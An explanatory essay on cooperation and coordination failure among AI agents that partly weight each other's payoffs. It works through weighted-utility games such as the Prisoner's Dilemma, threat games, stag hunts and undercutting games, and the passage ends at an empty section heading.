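# Coordination failures among AI agents that partly value each other's payoffs

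## Weighted payoffs, games played in turns, and credible threats

In a multi-agent system, several agents act, and the result for each depends on what the others do. AI agents usually act for somebody, as when a program books meetings for its user or steers a car for its passenger. Such agents can obstruct one another even when each serves its own user well. One natural remedy is to design each agent to count the others' gains and losses alongside its own. If every agent cares somewhat about the others, will they act well together?

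Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still produce poor outcomes for them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies agents that act for human principals. It assumes that each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and makes the best possible choice given what the other agent does. Even then, there are games whose only stable outcome falls arbitrarily far short of the best the principals could have had. Making agents care about each other's payoffs might close this gap, and this is easier to arrange in software than among people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that sports teammates rarely share exactly the same objectives, since each may also want to score the winning point, whereas a designer can more easily give several AI agents precisely the same goal. Presumably a designer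 can also make each agent value the others' payoffs only in part.

Here, an AI agent "cares" about another if the other's gains and losses enter into whatever the first agent's choices maximise. The word is shorthand and implies nothing about feelings.

### Payoffs, utilities and the weight θ

An agent's payoff is what the agent itself gets from an outcome, before any concern for others enters. Its utility is what its choices maximise, with that concern included. For two agents A and B with payoffs *a* and *b*, the simplest link between the two is

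utility of A = *a* + θ × *b*

where θ (theta) is the amount that one unit of B's payoff counts for A, when a unit of A's own payoff counts 1. A selfish agent has θ = 0 and an agent with full concern has θ = 1; anything between is partial concern. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of how economists model unselfish behaviour, treats a constant weight of this sort as the simplest case, with a positive weight for altruism and a negative one for spite. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, reads the sign the same way. Other writers split a total weight of 1 between the two agents, as (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff. Dividing through gives θ = α/(1 − α), so an α of one half is already full concern.

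Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If A takes the motorway and B the beachfront, their payoffs are 6 and 2. If both cars have θ = 1/2, their utilities are 7 and 5, although neither journey is any faster or more pleasant. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, notes as a drawback of the formula that a higher θ can raise everyone's utility without changing anyone's behaviour. He therefore judges outcomes by the sum of payoffs and uses utilities only to predict what agents will do. The analysis below does the same.

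A constant θ is a simplification, and economists have proposed several richer rules. According to Sobel's survey, Fehr and Schmidt make the weight positive when an agent is ahead of the other and negative when it is behind. Charness and Rabin keep it positive throughout but make it larger towards those who are worse off. In Levine's model, the weight increases with the other party's altruism. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) replace the weighted sum of payoffs with a rule that derives the altruist's preferences from the other party's. Rules like these can capture human conduct that a constant misses, such as generosity in one experiment and apparent malice in the next. The advantage of a constant is that one can vary a single number while keeping the rest of the game fixed.

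### Caring about a payoff and caring about a utility

In the formula above, A cares about B's payoff. A could instead care about B's utility, which already includes B's concern for A. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, prefer this second version because B's payoff alone is only a proxy for how well B is doing in B's own view. They borrow Bell and Keeney's example of a couple at dinner. Her enjoyment of the meal makes him happier, which makes her happier, and so on without end. Bell and Keeney saw this loop as a reason to leave out the other person's utility, since it counts the same enjoyment repeatedly.

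Often the loop does settle. Let A put weight *w* on B's utility and 1 − *w* on its own payoff, and let B put weight *z* on A's utility and 1 − *z* on its own payoff. Each utility now appears in the definition of the other. Povey solves the pair of equations and gets

utility of A = [(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w*(1 − *z*) × *b*] / (1 − *wz*)

which contains payoffs only. Dividing B's coefficient by A's gives the θ that A in effect has, *w*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *w*). With *w* = *z* = 1/2 this is 1/2. Had A put the same half weight on B's payoff instead of B's utility, θ would have been 1. The effective concern is weaker because part of what A values in B's utility is B's regard for A, and that leads back to A's own payoff. There is an odd consequence for anyone designing agents. Keep *w* at one half and raise *z* from 0 to 0.9, so that B becomes much more caring, and A's effective θ falls from 1 to 0.1. Nobody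 has touched A.

In other cases the loop does not settle on a single sensible answer. When both weights equal 1, the equations reduce to saying that the two utilities are equal, which, as Simon and colleagues observe, gives no information about how well either party is doing. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives worse examples. If each agent's utility is 1 plus the other's, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If each utility is the square root of the other's, two pairs do, one with both at 0 and one with both at 1, and the game provides no basis for choosing between them. If each utility is the agent's own payoff plus twice the other's utility, there is exactly one solution, but it is absurd. A's utility is −(*a* + 2*b*)/3, so both agents are worse off whenever either payoff rises, even though each puts positive weight on its own payoff and on the other's utility.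 *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when systems of this kind yield a single set of utilities for each allocation. For two agents whose utilities add up in this way, with positive weights, the condition is roughly that the product of the weights is below 1, so that each trip round the loop adds less than the one before.

Ray and Vohra also prove an efficiency result for the well-behaved systems, in which the loop between utilities always settles on one stable answer. If each agent's utility depends only on its own action and on the others' utilities, then every equilibrium (a set of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone) is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. This holds for spiteful agents as well as loving ones. The theorem doesn't cover most strategic problems, because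 it requires that B's action affect A only through B's utility, and in most such problems actions also interfere with other agents directly. For example, a second car on the motorway slows the first whether or not the second car's passenger enjoys the ride. Ray and Vohra show that a standard social dilemma can be put into the required form, but only by breaking one of the theorem's conditions.

From here on, concern means concern for the other agent's payoff. This restriction loses little. If agents instead value each other's utility, and the system is additive and well-behaved, solving it gives a system in which they value each other's payoffs, with each agent's θ unchanged.

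Both versions assume that payoffs can be compared between agents. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding two people's utilities requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can be measured against the other's, but not a common zero point. The same holds for θ × *b*. Adding 100 to all of B's payoffs changes none of A's choices, but recording them in cents instead of dollars multiplies A's concern for B by a hundred. Many economists have doubted that any common unit exists, since nobody has direct access to another mind. Harsanyi thought they exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes, but he conceded it for cases such as the pleasure that others claim to take in very esoteric art.

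Two reward functions that differ only in scale and starting point describe the same preferences, so comparing the raw numbers inside two AI agents doesn't show whose gain is larger. Sourbut and colleagues therefore standardize every utility function before comparing any two, by subtracting a constant and dividing by a measure of spread. They acknowledge that there are many ways to choose the constant and the measure. A θ of 0.5 is meaningful only once the units are fixed, and the examples below use money.

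### The demand game

An agent's best reply to another agent's action is the action that gives it the highest utility. In an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. If the other car takes the motorway, a selfish car gets 3 from the motorway and 2 from the beachfront. If the other car takes the beachfront, the motorway yields 6 and the beachfront 0. The motorway is the best reply in both cases, so two selfish cars both take it and get 3 each.

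The cars choose at the same moment. When agents move in turn, the later mover knows what the earlier one did, and a strategy has to include an instruction for every possible situation, even those that never come up. Threats and promises are found among these unused instructions.

A demands 3 from B. If B concedes, A gains 3 and B loses 3. If B refuses, A can either inflict a harm of 4 on B and lose 1 itself, or do nothing, which leaves both unaffected. Both agents are selfish, and both know all of this. The table lists the payoffs, A's first, for each combination of plans.

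| | A's plan: punish a refusal | A's plan: let a refusal drop |
|---|---|---|
| B concedes | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| B refuses | −1, −4 | 0, 0 |

Two cells are equilibria. In one, B refuses and A does not punish. In the other, A plans to punish refusal and B concedes. The second is an equilibrium because B would rather lose 3 than 4 and A gets its highest possible payoff. But it depends on a plan that A never has to carry out, and the table does not show whether A would punish if B refused.

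We can answer that with backward induction, which starts at the end of the game. If B has refused, punishing it leaves A with −1 and dropping the matter leaves A with 0. The demand has already failed and A gains nothing from harming B, so a selfish A lets it drop. B can predict this, so it chooses between losing 3 by conceding and losing nothing by refusing, and it refuses. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every agent would also act optimally at points that play never reaches. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game is "refuse, let it drop".

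A threat is credible if its maker would want to carry it out when the time came, or is bound to do so. A's threat meets neither condition, and announcing it more forcefully would not change that. In a research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation analyses a threat game with this structure and concludes that rational agents that meet once and cannot bind themselves never carry out threats, because such threats are not credible.

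B's best choice depends on how likely it thinks A is to punish. If B puts a probability *p* on punishment, it loses 4*p* on average by refusing and 3 by conceding, so it should concede only when *p* exceeds three quarters. An A whose motives are hard to read can therefore profit from a threat that a transparent A could not make. But B may guess wrong and refuse, and A may then punish. That leaves A with −1 and B with −4, which is worse for both than either of the other outcomes. Punishment destroys 5 in total, while a concession only moves 3 from B to A.

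The same logic applies to promises. Suppose B can give A 1, which A can turn into 3, and A promises to give 2 back. Each would end up 1 better off. But once A has the 3, a selfish A does best by keeping it all. B foresees this and gives nothing. Both miss out on the gain, so A would benefit from a way to make itself trustworthy.

People do not always behave as backward induction predicts. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second accepts or rejects the division. If the second rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer next to nothing. In a review of the experiments, however, Sobel reports that offers below a fifth of the sum are rare and that responders do turn offers down. More than half of the proposals in a typical experiment give the responder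 between 40 and 50 per cent. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out in its agenda that refusing a low offer amounts to carrying out a costly threat after it has failed to deter, and raises the possibility that AI systems could acquire similar habits from training among other agents. The result can also be explained by the difference between money payoffs and utilities, since a responder who dislikes unfairness may be maximising something other than money.

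The agenda lists two ways for agents to gain credibility besides a disposition of this kind. Agents that meet repeatedly can build a reputation for doing what they say they will do. An agent can also remove its option to back down, or attach a penalty to doing so. In the demand game, a penalty of more than 1 for leaving a refusal unpunished would be enough. A would then punish a refusal, and B, knowing this, would concede.

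### Three ways to miss a good outcome

"Coordination failure" loosely describes any case where agents reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, or lower in total payoff, than another they could have sustained together. The term covers three different problems, and a solution to one may not help with the others.

Sometimes the agents miss an equilibrium that they would all prefer. Two programs that could both move to a better data format may stay with the old one because neither gains by switching alone. Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of this second kind of failure with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They fine-tuned one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules as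 they described them, under which drivers pull to the left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without fine-tuning. Both copies had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, but they had no shared convention and no chance to agree on one. The problem would have been easy if they could have communicated, since a driver in that position has no reason to lie about which way it will turn.

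Talk helps less when the agents prefer different equilibria, as in the demand game, where A does better in one equilibrium and B in the other. With the moves in the order given, backward induction selects the equilibrium B prefers. But if both agents can commit beforehand, A to punishing and B to refusing, the order of moves no longer rules out a clash. Each has a reason to commit first and to hope that the other has not. If both commit, they get the one outcome in the table that neither wants. Concern for each other may soften this conflict, but the agents can still rank the equilibria differently if that concern is less than full.

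In the remaining case, the good outcome is not an equilibrium. The two cars on the motorway get 3 each, a total of 6. Sending one of them along the beachfront would raise the total to 8, but discussion cannot get them there, because whichever car has the beachfront gains by switching back. The broken promise is a worse case of the same problem, because both agents would be better off with the outcome they cannot reach. Reaching the good outcome requires changing the payoffs, the weights, or what the agents can commit to.

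Hammond and colleagues classify failures differently, by whether the agents have the same objectives (miscoordination) or different ones that partly overlap (conflict). If both agents have weight θ = 1, each maximises *a* + *b*, so they have the same objectives and missed equilibria are the only possible kind of failure. With any smaller weight, all three kinds of failure are possible, depending on the game.

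### Where an agent's weight could come from, and four views of what it does

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a designer can write θ directly into the reward function by adding a fraction of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. Much of the research on cooperation in AI goes further and gives every agent the same reward. The methods for language models are less direct. A developer can fine-tune the model on examples of considerate conduct, or a user can instruct it to take the other side's interests into account, but experiments are needed to determine whether either method produces anything as steady as a fixed θ. Selection could also produce such preferences without a designer intending it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines when altruism or spite can arise in a population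 because agents with such preferences do better than their rivals.

Views differ on what a positive weight on other agents' payoffs accomplishes. The most optimistic view is that enough concern brings cooperation, because an agent that weights others' losses nearly as heavily as its own has little to gain by exploiting them. A second view is that partial concern creates new coordination problems, since an intermediate weight can replace one obvious action with several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. A third is that concern for others makes threats of punishment less credible, which weakens any cooperation that depends on fear of retaliation. A fourth is that how much agents care about each other matters less than whether they can bind themselves to actions and prove to one another that they will follow through.

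## The view that enough concern for others brings cooperation

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. One response is to change what the agents want. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, best known for explaining how selfish players can come to cooperate, also wrote in 1984 that teaching people to care about others' welfare is an excellent way to promote cooperation. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) cites that remark and calculates how much concern particular games require. Many require much less than full concern, which is the main reason to take this view seriously.

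### The Prisoner's Dilemma with weights

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their payoffs, with A's listed first, followed by A's utility when A puts weight θ on B's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 (utility 3 + 3θ) | 0, 5 (utility 5θ) |
| A defects | 5, 0 (utility 5) | 1, 1 (utility 1 + θ) |

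If A is selfish, it defects whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 when B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when B defects. B reasons the same way, so they end with a total of 2, when they would have had 6 if both had cooperated.

If B defects, cooperating gives A 5θ and defecting gives 1 + θ, so cooperating is a best reply once θ reaches 1/4. If B cooperates, cooperating gives A 3 + 3θ and defecting gives 5, so θ has to reach 2/3. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is A's best action whatever B does. If both agents' weights are above 2/3, both cooperate.

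Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (temptation, here 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0). Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives the thresholds for any such game:

against a defector: θ = (P − S)/(T − P)

against a cooperator: θ = (T − R)/(R − S)

Each fraction is A's loss from cooperating divided by B's gain. If B defects, A loses 1 by cooperating and B gains 4. If B cooperates, A loses 2 and B gains 3. When the weight A puts on B's payoff is between 1/4 and 2/3, A's best action depends on B's, and the second view starts from the problems this causes.

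Human behaviour fits these ratios to some extent. Hashidate cites an experiment in which Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini held T, P and S at 7, 2 and 1 and raised R from 3 to 6. This lowered the θ needed against a cooperator from 2 to 1/5, and the rate of cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent. The rise is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence that concern for others caused it. People who merely expected others to cooperate more when it paid more, and who liked to respond in kind, would have behaved similarly.

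When θ is above 2/3, cooperation is an agent's dominant strategy, so it cooperates even in a single meeting with a stranger, with no shared history or means of punishment. The usual explanation of cooperation among selfish agents relies instead on repeated meetings and the fear of retaliation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that endless repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. If the agents know which round is the last, backward induction often rules out cooperation altogether.

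### When every agent has full concern

If θ = 1 for every agent, they all share one objective, the sum of everyone's payoffs. Any outcome that maximizes this sum is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the sum, and therefore its own utility, by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The proof works for any number of agents, whether they move simultaneously or in turn.

Agents can keep to the best outcome with less than full concern for each other. Suppose an agent could leave that outcome and raise its own payoff by *g* while lowering the others' combined payoff by *h*. Its utility would change by *g* − θ*h*, so it stays put if θ is at least *g*/*h*. This ratio is never above 1, because no move can raise the total payoff above that of the best outcome. In the earlier example of two cars, the one on the beachfront could gain 1 by switching to the motorway, which would lower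 the other car's payoff by 3. A weight of 1/3 is therefore enough to keep it on the beachfront.

Apt and Schäfer reach this result slightly differently, by asking what share of the group's total payoff one must add to each agent's own payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. A share of 1 in their measure corresponds to θ = 1/2, and an infinite share to θ = 1. They prove that the share is finite in every finite game with a single best outcome, so in each of these games some weight below full concern is enough to make that outcome an equilibrium.

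Large groups do not always need more concern than small ones. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for *n* agents, cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives *b* to each of the others. Their threshold, converted to θ, is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1)), which falls as the group grows. They also study a public goods game, where agents pay into a fund that is multiplied and then split equally. If the fund doubles the contributions, the threshold is 1/3 for four agents and rises with group size, but never exceeds 1/2. Both results assume that an agent applies θ to each of the others separately, so its total concern for the group grows with the group's size.

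In other games, no weight below 1 is enough to sustain the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer's examples include firms that compete by choosing how much to produce and users who draw on a common resource. Agents in these games can adjust their actions by tiny amounts. At the best outcome, an agent that takes slightly more reduces the others' total payoff by almost exactly what it gains, so with any weight below 1 it still has a reason to take more. The resulting loss may be small. If two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their combined output, selfish firms earn 89 per cent of the highest possible joint profit, and firms with θ = 1/2 earn 98 per cent.

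The highest joint profit in this example is what a cartel would earn at its customers' expense, so agents that care only about one another can cooperate very well against everybody else. Sobel observes that any model of this kind must specify whose payoffs an agent cares about, and that the choice is seldom obvious even in a laboratory, where subjects might care about the other players but not about the experimenter who pays them.

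The shared-objective result has a further gap, because it guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium but there may be others. If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are changed from 5, 3, 1, 0 to 5, 4, 3, 0 and both agents have full concern, mutual cooperation gives each a utility of 8 and mutual defection gives each 6. An agent that cooperated alone would reduce that 6 to 5, so two fully caring agents can get stuck defecting. Willis and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a social dilemma as a game where each agent's cooperation raises the total payoff whatever the others do. Full concern makes cooperation dominant in every dilemma of that sort, including the original 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

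### Promises, transfers and a dislike of inequality

Suppose A has promised to do something that lowers its own payoff by *k* and raises B's by *b*. If θ is the weight A gives to B's payoff, keeping the promise changes A's utility by θ*b* − *k*, so A keeps it if θ is at least *k*/*b*. If A has promised an hour of its computing time to save B three hours, a θ of 1/3 is enough to make the promise credible. But the promise itself doesn't affect what A does. A would do the same favour without having promised, and if the job turned out to need two hours, an A with θ = 1/3 would break the promise.

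The promise in the earlier example is harder to keep. B gives A 1, A turns it into 3, and A has promised to hand back 2. Repaying costs A as much as B gains, so *k* = *b*, and A will refuse unless it values B's payoff as much as its own. Even then, A is indifferent. The exchange may still go ahead, because if B has a θ of 1/3 or more, it is willing to lose 1 so that A can have 3, even if it expects nothing back. The total gain is 2 whether or not A repays, so breaking the promise does not lower the total. But without repayment, B is worse off than if it had kept its money.

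Concern for the plain total often has this defect. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give the example of a healthy person who has to donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. Some models therefore add a dislike of inequality. The best known comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two agents with payoffs *a* and *b*, it is

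utility of A = *a* − α × max(*b* − *a*, 0) − β × max(*a* − *b*, 0)

where α measures how much A minds being behind and β how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded. An agent with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead, which they find implausible.

While A is ahead, the formula is equivalent to a weight of θ = β/(1 − β). At β = 0.5, A is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to B. Above 0.5, A prefers to give until the two are level, which would have prevented the broken promise. After B's gift, A is up 3 and B is down 1, so an A with β above 0.5 will hand back exactly 2, leaving each up 1.

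The drawback is that such an agent cooperates only with other cooperators, because A's weight on B's payoff becomes negative when A is behind. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, A will cooperate with a cooperator if β is at least 0.4, but it will never cooperate with a defector, since doing so would lower its payoff by 1 and leave it 5 behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however strongly the agents dislike inequality. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a single selfish player can reduce everyone else's contributions to a public good to zero, even if the others care a great deal about equity. An agent with a constant θ above 2/3 would cooperate even with a defector, and would be exploited.

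Xu and colleagues try another correction, taking the logarithm of each payoff before weighting it so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. The threshold against a cooperator becomes log(T/R)/log(R/S). This formula requires positive payoffs, and the threshold depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all four payoffs in the dilemma gives a threshold of about 0.29, while adding 10 gives about 0.55. The ordinary weighted sum gives 2/3 in both cases. A designer who wanted this kind of fairness would have to decide what counts as zero payoff before choosing a weight.

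### The argument from design

A developer can write concern for others into an AI agent's objective, whereas in nature a disposition to help others at one's own expense has to survive competition with less generous dispositions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in an introductory course, raises this as an objection to the field's focus on conflicts of interest. Game theory is inspired by individualistic human behaviour, which AI agents need not imitate. If a moderate weight on others' payoffs resolves many dilemmas, the developer's task looks manageable.

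The Foundation replies that there are clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, because agents usually serve different principals. Suppose an agent is buying a machine that is worth 100 to its user and costs the seller 60 to supply. The price only moves money between the two sides. With θ = 2/3, the weight that secures cooperation in the dilemma, the buyer's agent will accept any price up to 180, because at 180 two thirds of the seller's gain of 120 exactly offsets its user's loss of 80. A selfish seller's agent that knew this would ask for nearly 180, and the user would presumably look for a different agent.

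This puts the principals in a dilemma of their own. Suppose each can send either a selfish agent or one with a weight above 2/3 to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two caring agents earn their principals 3 each, and two selfish agents earn them 1 each. If a caring agent meets a selfish one, the caring agent's principal gets 0 and the other gets 5. These are the payoffs of the original game, so a selfish principal does best to send a selfish agent. Willis and colleagues similarly worry that independent, self-interested agents may have no good reason to adopt built-in prosocial motives.

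Defenders of the view can answer that the principals do not always choose separately. One company may supply the agents on both sides, or a platform may require a minimum level of concern from every agent that trades on it. Cooperation may also not require every agent to care about the others. Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem describes games in which one altruist who moves last, and has money to hand out, leads selfish agents to act in the group's interest.

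Principals who choose separately could share payoffs by contract, as Willis and colleagues propose. Each keeps a fraction *s* of what its agent earns and passes the rest to the other. An agent that serves only its own principal then maximises *s* × own payoff + (1 − *s*) × other's payoff, which is equivalent to θ = (1 − *s*)/*s*. In their version of the dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is dominant if each principal keeps less than three quarters. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each has to keep less than three fifths. Signing raises each principal's payoff from 1 to 3, and neither risks being the only one to share.

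The contract can also have agents share with only some of the others. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of three agents in which each can help only the next. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, they can keep at most 3/5 of their payoffs. If each shares only with the agent whose choices affect it, they can keep up to 3/4. This approach requires a currency that the parties value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. Those requirements are a considerable concession to the fourth view, that binding commitments matter more than how much agents care.

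### What the weights have to be like

For concern alone to bring cooperation, the weights must first be high enough for the game. The necessary θ was 1/3 on the road, 2/3 in the dilemma and 1 for a pure transfer, so a developer who fixes one number in advance cannot be sure it will be enough in every game. When a game is too complicated for a formula, researchers can look for the threshold by experiment. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) do this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* by training agents that exchange more and more of their rewards.

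Agents often need to know each other's weights as well. Hashidate, whose model draws weights from the range between the two thresholds, where beliefs matter most, concludes that agents' beliefs about one another's altruism matter more for cooperation than the altruism itself. That is too strong for agents above both thresholds, which cooperate whatever they believe. But beliefs can matter even under full concern. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, a fully caring agent should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 25% likely to cooperate. And a selfish B deciding whether to rely on A's promise must base that decision entirely on its estimate of A's motives.

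The weights must also stay stable. Hashidate cites evidence that people's preferences about how to divide payoffs are fairly stable across games and over time, but a developer can retrain an AI agent overnight, and a user can give it new instructions in the middle of a task. Suppose A has θ = 0.8 when it promises B a favour that lowers A's own payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2. If θ has dropped to 0.3 by the time the favour is due, A will break the promise, even though B measured A's concern correctly when A made it.

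## The view that partial concern creates new coordination problems

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. Two such agents each have to guess what the other will do, whereas two selfish agents should defect regardless, even though the result is bad for both. In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, Corts (2006) claims that partial concern for others can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. He also claims that agents that care about each other somewhat, but less than about themselves, can end up with a lower total payoff than selfish agents even when there is nothing to coordinate.

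### The exam game

As an example of the first claim, two students, A and B, each decide whether to study for an exam. A student who does not study suffers badly if the other studies, as might happen if marks depend on rank. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

| | B studies | B does not study |
|---|---|---|
| A studies | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| A does not study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A selfish student studies regardless of what the other does, since studying is better by 6 if the other studies and by 2 if not. Both therefore study, and their total payoff is 4, the highest in the table.

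Now suppose each student puts weight θ on the other's payoff. If B is idle, A's utility is 2 − 4θ from studying and 0 from staying idle, so A prefers to stay idle when θ > 1/2. Studying is still the best reply to a student who studies, so the game now has two equilibria, one where both study and get 2 each and one where both stay idle and get 0 each. The idle equilibrium exists only because the students care about each other.

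Whether the students land in the bad equilibrium depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will study with probability *q*. Compared with idling, studying raises A's utility by 6 if B studies and lowers it by 4θ − 2 if B idles. A should therefore study if *q* is at least 1/7 when θ = 3/4, and if *q* is at least 1/4 when θ = 1. A student would idle only if fairly sure that the other will too, so only a narrow range of beliefs supports the bad equilibrium. That range widens as concern increases and is widest at full concern.

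### How a rising weight changes the type of game

As θ rises, a symmetric game with two actions can change type. With T, R, P and S as before, the type depends on the agents' best replies. One action may be dominant, each agent may want to match the other (as the caring students do), or each may want to do the opposite of the other.

A weight of θ multiplies R and P by 1 + θ and turns S and T into S + θT and T + θS. The last two get closer as θ rises, and both equal S + T at θ = 1. A fully caring agent therefore compares only three totals: 2R if both cooperate, S + T if one does, and 2P if neither does. If S + T lies between the other two, one action is dominant. If S + T is the lowest, as in the exam game, there are two equilibria in which the agents choose the same action. If it is the highest, there are two equilibria in which they choose different actions.

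The two cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road are an example of the last kind. Their total is 6 if both take the motorway, 8 if they split up and 0 if both take the beachfront. From θ = 1/3 upwards, there are two good equilibria, which differ in which car takes the slower beachfront road. If the cars have no way to settle this, both may take the beachfront and get 0 each, whereas selfish cars would have got 3 each. In the equilibrium where both cars randomise, each takes the motorway with probability 14/15 at θ = 1/2, for an expected total of 6.2. At full concern, the probability is 4/5 and the expected total is 6.4, so the cars still miss most of the possible gain of 2 from splitting up.

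Defection is dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma when θ, the weight each agent puts on the other's payoff, is zero. How the game changes as θ rises depends on whether temptation (T − R) or fear of exploitation (P − S) is larger. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, temptation is 2 and fear is 1, so cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile before cooperating with a cooperator does. Between θ = 1/4 and θ = 2/3, the game is Chicken, and each agent prefers to defect while the other cooperates. At θ = 1/2, a lone defector has a utility of 5, two cooperators have 4.5 each, a lone cooperator has 2.5 and two defectors have 1.5 each.

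With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, temptation is 1 and fear is 2, so as θ rises, cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile before cooperating with a defector does. Between θ = 1/3 and θ = 1, this dilemma is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone. At θ = 1/2, each agent has a utility of 4.5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator has 2 and the defector has 4. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if an agent thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate.

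If temptation and fear are equal, the two thresholds coincide, the intermediate range disappears, and concern creates no coordination problem. Temptation and fear are equal whenever cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other agent's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the other agent does.

These two dilemmas also show that a new coordination problem does not always leave agents worse off. Selfish agents both defect, and no outcome in either game has a lower total, so caring agents that guess wrong do no worse than selfish ones. In the Chicken game at θ = 1/2, if both agents randomise, each cooperates two thirds of the time and the expected total is 5.1, compared with 2 for selfish agents. The exam and the two cars are more worrying, because miscoordination there can lead to a worse result than selfishness does.

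### An undercutting game

A game with many actions can acquire many equilibria at once. In the lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a game in which two agents each supply part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the lower choice determines the quality of the whole. Both agents receive a payoff equal to that quality. The lower chooser also gets a bonus of 22, or each gets 11 if they choose the same. If both choose 100, each gets 111, but either could get 112 by dropping to 90. The same incentive to go one step lower exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium between selfish agents is 0, 0, where each gets 11. Conitzer uses the game to show that agents whose interests are almost perfectly aligned can still do terribly.

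Very little concern is enough to stop agents from repeatedly undercutting each other. Dropping from 100 to 90 raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 21, so any θ above 1/21 removes the incentive to drop. But this holds at every level, so all eleven pairs of equal choices become equilibria, including (0, 0).

In a smaller version built for illustration, each agent picks a quality from 0 to 10. If the choices are equal, both agents receive that number. Otherwise, the agent that chose lower receives the lower number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. An agent that undercuts an equal choice of *q* by one step therefore receives *q* + 1 instead of *q* and leaves the other with *q* − 3. This changes its utility by 1 − 3θ, where θ is the weight it places on the other's payoff. When θ is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 0, but when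 θ is above 1/3, all eleven equal choices are equilibria.

Any two neighbouring qualities in this game form the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma with a constant added to every payoff. Above θ = 1/3, each of the ten neighbouring pairs is therefore a stag hunt. At θ = 1/2, an agent deciding between 10 and 9 should choose 10 only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will, and the same threshold applies to every lower pair. An agent that is 60 per cent sure chooses 9. If the other agent foresees this and has doubts of its own, it may choose 8.

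However, not knowing what the other will choose is not enough to lead the agents to the lowest choice. An agent with θ = 1/2 that considers all eleven choices by the other equally likely does best by choosing 9. If both agents reason this way, they end up at 9, 9, which is an equilibrium. A selfish agent with the same belief would choose 6 or 7, and would undercut again once it realised that the other would do the same.

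### Lower totals with a single equilibrium

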